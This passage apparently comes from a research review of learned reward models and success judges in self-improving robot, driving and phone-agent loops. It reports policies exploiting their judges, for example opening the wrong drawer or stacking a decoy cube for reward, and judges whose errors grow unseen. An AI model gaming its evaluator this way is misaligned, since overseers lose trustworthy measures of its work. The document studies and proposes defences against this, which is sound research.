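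This is good evidence that the method of retraining matters, but the critics differed in more than their labels. The true-label critic learned to predict scores and kept its older data, while the other learned only to prefer some paths over others. Preferences don't determine how high a score should be, so its scores could have drifted upwards for that reason too. Both versions retrained the critic, so the comparison can't show whether true-label retraining was better than none.

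The overstatement also didn't grow. After the first round, the critics under both methods mostly underestimated the policies' improvement on the loop's own frames. If a critic's bias toward its own picks simply reinforced itself every round, its error should have kept rising.

A pessimistic critic can also reject real improvements. In a separate driving loop, the policy learned from expert driving on new frames in every round, and real improvements were common. A learned critic accepted only one of 11 new policies that were clearly better than the starting policy. Using the critic to choose which policies to accept raised the score in Boston from 0.638 to 0.649, compared with 0.674 when the choice was based on true Boston scores.

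Some of the driving errors were present before any retraining. Before the first round, the critic's picks scored an average of 0.010 higher than the policy's own first choices in the training cities, but 0.042 lower in Boston. The critic also gave passing scores to 38% of the worst possible plans in Boston, compared with 16% in the training cities.

Even an exact judge would have accepted worse policies using the loop's data. In three further runs that started from a fully trained driving policy, its successors gained about 0.05 on the loop's own evaluation frames but lost between 0.075 and 0.107 in Boston. With true scores on the loop's frames, the test would still have accepted eight of 15 new policies, all of which did worse in Boston. The improvement on the evaluation frames didn't carry over to other roads, and the new city wasn't the main reason, since most of the loss also appeared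 on unused recordings from the training cities.

All these loops ran in simulation. The manipulation tasks were short and similar, the driving benchmark replayed recorded traffic that couldn't react to the car, and each version was run with only three random seeds per task. Huang and colleagues drove a real van, but only to compare two finished policies. The results show that retraining can damage a judge in a particular way, but how often it does so could be quite different on longer tasks or with another training method.

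### What a frozen judge does to a robot policy

A separate experiment shows that errors can spread even when the reward model is never retrained. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. The upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling it instead counted as a wrong-object failure.

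The researchers repeated the training with a second frozen reward model, RoboReward-8B, and with the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in 512 test attempts, averaged over three to five training runs.

| Source of reward | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
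| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training with the learned rewards made the policy better at opening the right drawer, but also better at opening the wrong one by about the same amount. A developer watching only the success rate would have concluded that the learned rewards worked. The pattern carried over to a physical robot without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

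Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. Given one success and one failure by the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, and those are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is just an average of the two comparisons, weighted by how common each type of failure is:

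(72/424) × 0.54 + (352/424) × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The same researchers explain which behaviour will spread. In a standard form of reward training, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting behaviour. The probabilities then have to be rescaled to add up to 1. While training has changed the policy only a little, this gives

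relative growth of an outcome ≈ (1/β) × (its average reward − the average reward of all attempts)

On the drawer task, successes had an average reward of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures were both well above the overall average, so both became more common, while ordinary failures, which averaged about 0.18, became less common. Wrong-object failures didn't have to score higher than successes to increase. This differs slightly from the usual picture of a policy abandoning good behaviour for an exploit, although the formula also allows that if the exploit earns the highest scores.

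The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the two kinds of stack competed directly. Under the rule, decoy stacks should become more common only if they scored higher than correct ones. The researchers predicted this increase for one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Across all their main experiments, the rule was correct in all nine cases, seven of which they had predicted in advance.

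The new mix of failures would also raise Robometer's measured error rate, as in the earlier examples with a frozen judge. In one large set of drawer attempts, Robometer's success detector accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures. If those rates hold for the policies in the table, the detector would accept about 17% of all failures before training and about 32% afterwards. Some of the increases in the soup-can experiments were of similar size.

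*Robometer* (2026), which introduced the model of the same name, had already found that RoboReward often gave the highest scores when a robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene. This produced many false positives during training. Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in Robometer.

A fixed reward model can rank attempts more accurately after the policy changes. *Large Reward Models* (2026) tested fixed reward models on 80 simulated attempts, some by a starting policy and some by the same policy after reinforcement learning. A model that predicted task completion ranked a more successful attempt above a less successful one in 45% of pairs from the starting policy and 64% from the trained policy. For a model that predicted progress, the figure rose from 80% to 93%. The trained policy may simply have produced clearer successes and failures. The sample is small, but the result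 is a reason not to assume that every reward model needs updating as soon as the policy changes.

### Retraining on outcomes instead of verdicts

The drawer experiments suggest that good labels help when a judge needs updating. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 drawer attempts with true labels from the simulator. Three quarters of the attempts came from policies in earlier training runs, including some that had learned to exploit a reward model. They froze the classifier and used it as the reward for a policy that had already received some reward training. Over six runs, success rose by 15.8 percentage points, with no increase in wrong-object failures. Using Robometer as the reward for the same starting policy raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points.

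A success detector can therefore learn from behaviour that an earlier detector misjudged, as long as the labels come from another source. If Robometer's detector had labelled the same attempts, most wrong-object failures would have entered the training set as successes. Nobody retrained it this way, but such retraining would probably have taught it to accept nearly all of these failures, as in the soup-can example.

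Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original position in the simulator, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer. An attempt could no longer earn reward by moving the wrong object. In one stacking arrangement, wrong-object stacks fell from 69% to zero and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82%. The method works only where a simulator can reset individual objects, and it removes only this kind of error.

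Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, retrained a reward model between rounds on physical robots. Their model estimates, at every moment of an attempt, the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. Its training target is

- at the last moment: the true outcome, 1 or 0
- at any earlier moment: the model's own estimate for the next moment

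Most of the targets are therefore pseudo-labels, but each sequence ends in a true outcome. If the model scores the end of a failed attempt at 0.9, the target there is 0, and the correction spreads to earlier steps as training continues. The soup-can detector had no such true outcome to correct its scores. Wu and colleagues also take the estimates from a slowly updated copy of the model, which keeps the targets from shifting with every training step.

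*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that success on two real tasks rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86% after two rounds. These final rates were 8 to 12 points higher than with a fixed reward model and the same amount of data and policy training. The advantage was 15 to 20 points in conditions unlike those in the original training data. The test was small, and Wu and colleagues did not include a version that labelled the final outcomes itself, so they did not measure how much true outcomes helped.

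## What published self-improving systems report about their judges

Most teams that retrain a judge inside a loop want a better agent, and their papers mainly show that the agent improved. Few teams keep a frozen copy of the judge for comparison, so readers can't easily tell what the retraining contributed. Published systems are also a skewed sample, because a team whose judge went badly wrong would probably fix or abandon the loop before publishing.

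*UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) present agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. RL with Evolving Rewards (Wu and colleagues) trains physical robots. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) is a useful contrast because its detectors score robot policies but are not used to train them.

| System | Source of labels | Judge retrained on them? | Rounds | Judge tested on independent labels after each round? |
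|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Genie | The judge itself | Yes | 3 | Yes, on single actions |
| MagicGUI-RMS | The judge, with GPT-4o able to overrule it | Only where the two disagree | 2 | Yes, on single actions |
| RL with Evolving Rewards | The outcome of each attempt | Yes | 2 | No |
| AutoEval | People | Yes, on its mistakes | As many as needed | Yes |

### A phone agent that labels its own practice

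UI-Genie's judge receives the task, recent screenshots and a proposed action, and classifies the action as correct or incorrect. Declaring the task finished counts as an action, so the judge also classifies whole attempts as successful or not. Before the self-improvement loop began, Xiao and colleagues trained the judge on 458,000 examples derived from human-annotated recordings. They made some of the negative examples by cutting successful attempts short or splicing in steps from other tasks.

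In each round, the agent proposes ten actions at every step, and the search continues along the five paths that the judge scores highest. The agent then trains on the finished attempts that the judge accepts as successful, and the judge trains on each step of those attempts, labelled as correct. If the judge wrongly accepts a 12-step attempt, the mistake can produce up to 12 wrong labels.

When an attempt fails, the agent tries five times to finish the task from each intermediate step. If any of the five succeeds, the step counts as correct. This rule can make the labels more lenient than the judge. Suppose the task can no longer be completed from a certain step, and the judge accepts 5% of failures. If its errors on the five attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

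1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If it always makes the same mistake on all five or on none, the chance stays at 5%. The true figure is probably in between.

The loop added 59,000 examples to the judge's training data, about 11% of the total. The tasks also became harder. The first round used instructions from existing datasets, the second used new ones written by a language model, and the third combined earlier failures with tasks that needed more than ten steps.

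On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks with its own rules for success, the agent's success rate rose from 18.1% before the first round to 38.7% after the third. The judge's score on single actions rose from 68.2% to 79.6%. Xiao and colleagues report that the largest improvement came in the first round and that both models continued to improve in the second and third.

The agent clearly got better, but the judge's score is harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues call it accuracy when they compare rounds, but the final figure is identical to the F1 score they report elsewhere. The usual formula is

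F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct actions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong actions it accepts, and FN the number of correct actions it rejects. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong actions, like this one, a judge that accepts everything scores 66.7%. If the starting figure is also an F1 score, the first judge was barely ahead of that.

The final score doesn't show the false-positive rate either. A judge that accepts 80% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones scores about 80%, but so does a judge that accepts every correct action and half of the wrong ones. The second judge would let far more wrong actions into the training data.

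The score also covers only single actions, while the judge's verdicts on finished attempts determine what the agent learns from. Xiao and colleagues report an F1 score of 82.1% for those verdicts, but only for the final judge.

### A second judge that can overrule the first

In MagicGUI-RMS, a specialised judge labels each of the agent's actions and suggests a replacement for any it labels wrong. GPT-4o, which the researchers did not train, acts as an arbiter and reviews both the verdict and the reasons for it. The action GPT-4o selects becomes training data for the agent, and cases where it overrules the specialised judge become training data for that judge.

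In one example, the user wanted cinema tickets for a particular date. The specialised judge approved a tap on "Confirm Seat Selection", which made sense for that screen, but GPT-4o detected that the screening was on the wrong date. To make the specialised judge more cautious, Li and colleagues penalised it more heavily in training for accepting a wrong action than for rejecting a correct one, because accepted mistakes could feed back into the loop.

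Over two rounds of 2,154 attempts each, the agent's success rate on single steps rose from 74.1% to 76.6% and then 78.6%. The specialised judge's rate rose from 73.6% to 76.5% and then 78.3%. Neither rate measures how often the judge accepted wrong actions.

The arbiter was not a reliable source of truth. On the researchers' own benchmark, GPT-4o was less accurate than the judge it was correcting:

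| Judge | Easy cases | Moderate cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised judge | 93.1% | 97.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Both together | 93.6% | 96.1% | 68.0% |

Accuracy on moderate cases fell when GPT-4o could overrule the specialised judge, so GPT-4o introduced more mistakes there than it corrected. In the loop, such mistakes would become training labels. The specialised judge still improved, so the labels were apparently good enough overall, but a stronger arbiter would presumably provide better ones.

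Errors that both judges make go uncorrected. Suppose the specialised judge accepts 200 wrong actions and GPT-4o overrules it on 120. Those 120 become correctly labelled training examples for the specialised judge. Both judges accept the other 80, so the specialised judge doesn't train on them, and the agent learns them as good actions.

If the judge learns perfectly from the 120, it will accept only 80 of the next 1,000 wrong actions, provided the agent's mix of mistakes stays the same. But the agent has been trained to repeat the mistakes that both judges accept. If these grow to 300 of the next 1,000, the judge's false-positive rate will rise from 20% to 30%, even though the two judges disagree less. Falling disagreement is therefore not good evidence that a judge has improved.

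Unlike the soup-can detector, this judge does not train on the errors it shares with the arbiter, so retraining doesn't directly reinforce them. But retraining doesn't correct them either, and the agent produces more of them, much as it would with a frozen judge. The filter in Mutual-Taught has a similar blind spot.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. For each pair of judges, it took the attempts that at least one got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. This share varied by pair and averaged 28%, which suggests that a second judge could catch many mistakes. But a majority vote of the three strongest judges reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected,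 so guessing scores 0.5. In MagicGUI-RMS, GPT-4o also receives the first judge's reasoning before it decides, which could make shared errors more common.

### Robot judges that learn from new attempts

RL with Evolving Rewards takes its final labels from the outcome of each attempt. Wu and colleagues don't say who or what judged the outcomes on the physical robots, though it was presumably a person. Each of the two rounds used 50 new attempts.

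These outcomes are sometimes changed before they reach the judge. Some failed attempts run out of time when they are close to succeeding, so Wu and colleagues give failures that resemble successes a target above zero. They use a separate model to represent each attempt as a point, group the successes into clusters, and measure how far each failure is from the nearest cluster. They then standardise the distances and convert them into targets between 0 and 1. Without further scaling, a failure at the average distance gets a target of 0.50, and one a standard deviation closer gets 0.73.

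This could cause the same problem as in the soup-can example, even if the original label is correct. A can held against the rim is close to a success, so it would probably get one of the highest targets among failures. The judge would then learn to give partial credit to failures that look like successes.

In simulation, the adjustment did no obvious harm. On 400 new attempts at the LIBERO tasks, the judge scored 0.98 at ranking successes above failures, where 1 is perfect. But those attempts came from the same kind of policy as the judge's training data, so the test doesn't show what would happen once a policy learned to exploit the partial credit.

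Wu and colleagues also tested the judge's pseudo-labels for earlier moments in an attempt by training another version that used the final outcome as the target at every moment. This version's final scores were slightly closer to the true outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.06, but its ranking score was lower, at 0.93. Pseudo-labels tied to a known outcome therefore seem to have done little harm.

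The comparison with a fixed judge on physical robots is weaker evidence for retraining than it first appears, because the fixed judge had also seen the improved policy's behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained it once on all 100 attempts, including the 50 from the improved policy, so the methods differed mainly in when each judge saw the data.

The retrained judge's advantage of 8 to 12 percentage points was also small for tests of 50 trials each. The standard error of each difference is about eight points, so chance could explain much of the advantage. Wu and colleagues did not measure the judge's accuracy after each round.

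Huang and colleagues' survey of 56 robot and driving loops, included in their paper on the soup-can experiment, lists two related systems, SARM2 and VLAW. SARM2 used a learned reward model to score attempts over three rounds, and VLAW used one based on a vision-language model over two. The survey's table doesn't record where the labels for updating these reward models came from, which matters more for confirmation bias than what scored the attempts.

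Both systems reported partial results by round. SARM2 mentioned the policy exploiting its judge, and VLAW measured the judge's errors but not exploitation. Among the other robot systems in the survey, SimpleVLA-RL took its verdicts from a simulator and π*0.6 took them from human raters. Robo-Dopamine used a reward model, and the survey notes that a policy could earn progress rewards by stopping short of the goal, much like the robot that stopped at the rim of the basket.

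None of the reports on the 56 loops includes both results for every round and a measured case of a policy exploiting its judge. Huang and colleagues designed their experiment to fill this gap. The gap doesn't mean that exploitation is rare, since few teams tried to measure it.

### A detector that people correct

AutoEval replaces the person who watches a robot and records whether it succeeded. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues collected about 1,000 images of successes and failures, labelled them by hand, and used them to train a detector. Collecting the images took less than ten minutes because a person could steer the robot through many states while the camera recorded.

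If the detector's accuracy was 95% or less, they ran it again, found the images it had misjudged, and added them to the training data with correct labels. Their guide describes doing this while a person steers the robot, so the new images don't necessarily show the mistakes a trained policy would make. But this process does the opposite of the soup-can loop, because it turns a confident mistake into a correctly labelled example.

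Across six policies and five tasks, AutoEval counted 408 successes in 1,500 trials, while human evaluation counted 379. Its count was higher in ten of the 30 combinations of policy and task, lower in two, and the same in the rest. False acceptances therefore outnumbered false rejections, but the detector did not cause all of them. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials more closely, they found three false successes that occurred because the robot had failed to reset the scene beforehand.

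The largest discrepancy was for the Open π0 policy on a cloth-folding task, where AutoEval counted 12 successes and human evaluators counted three. For the other five policies on the same task, the two counts differed by at most two. A detector that is accurate overall can therefore still greatly overcount one policy's successes, and this would matter more if that policy trained on the detector's labels.

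### Specialised training can make a detector worse elsewhere

FailBench tests whether detectors work beyond the data used to develop them. Five of its 13 judges were specialised failure detectors that other researchers had built by fine-tuning general models. Navasardyan and colleagues ran each one alongside its original model, and all five had lower average balanced accuracy than the model they started from:

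| Specialised detector | After specialised training | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of the differences are negligible, but in Guardian's case specialised training helped a great deal on familiar data and did some harm elsewhere, which left the averages nearly tied. Two of the sources in FailBench came from Guardian's own developers. On the other 11 sources used for the averages, Guardian scored 0.596 and its original model scored 0.639. The reported averages imply that on the developers' two sources, Guardian scored about 0.80 and the original model about 0.57.

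This pattern suggests that a detector trained on a limited range of robots and scenes loses some of its ability to judge others. A detector retrained only on one policy's latest attempts could lose ability in the same way. But FailBench doesn't prove that the narrow data caused the decline, because fine-tuning can also make a model forget for other reasons, such as too high a learning rate. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to fine-tune the same model on equally large datasets that differ only in variety.

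Unbalanced training data is another possible cause. On a balanced sample from its own source, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but about 80% of their test attempts were failures, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored almost as well. If the training data were similarly unbalanced, the detector may simply have learned to answer "failure".

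The soup-can loop had the opposite problem, where the detector ran short of failures and accepted too much. FailBench doesn't describe any of these detectors as retrained on their own verdicts, so its results are not evidence of confirmation bias.

### Why rising success leaves the question open

An agent can improve while its judge gets worse. To illustrate this, take UI-Genie's success rates before the first round and after the third, and combine them with invented acceptance rates for the judge:

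| | Before the first round | After the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 18.1% | 38.7% |
| Successes the judge accepts (invented) | 90% | 90% |
| Failures the judge accepts (invented) | 20% | 40% |
| Share of accepted attempts that are failures | 50% | 41% |

The judge now accepts failed attempts at twice the earlier rate, but failures make up a smaller share of the accepted attempts because the agent fails less often. Further training on these attempts could therefore still help. The agent's success rate could also have risen by the same amount if the judge had become more accurate or had not changed.

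A fall in success would be just as ambiguous, since the soup-can policy got worse when it trained on its own genuine successes. Comparing the retrained judge with a frozen copy would be more informative. This would take little extra work for UI-Genie, because AndroidLab's rules already determine whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers could run both judges on those attempts and compare their verdicts with the rule-based results.
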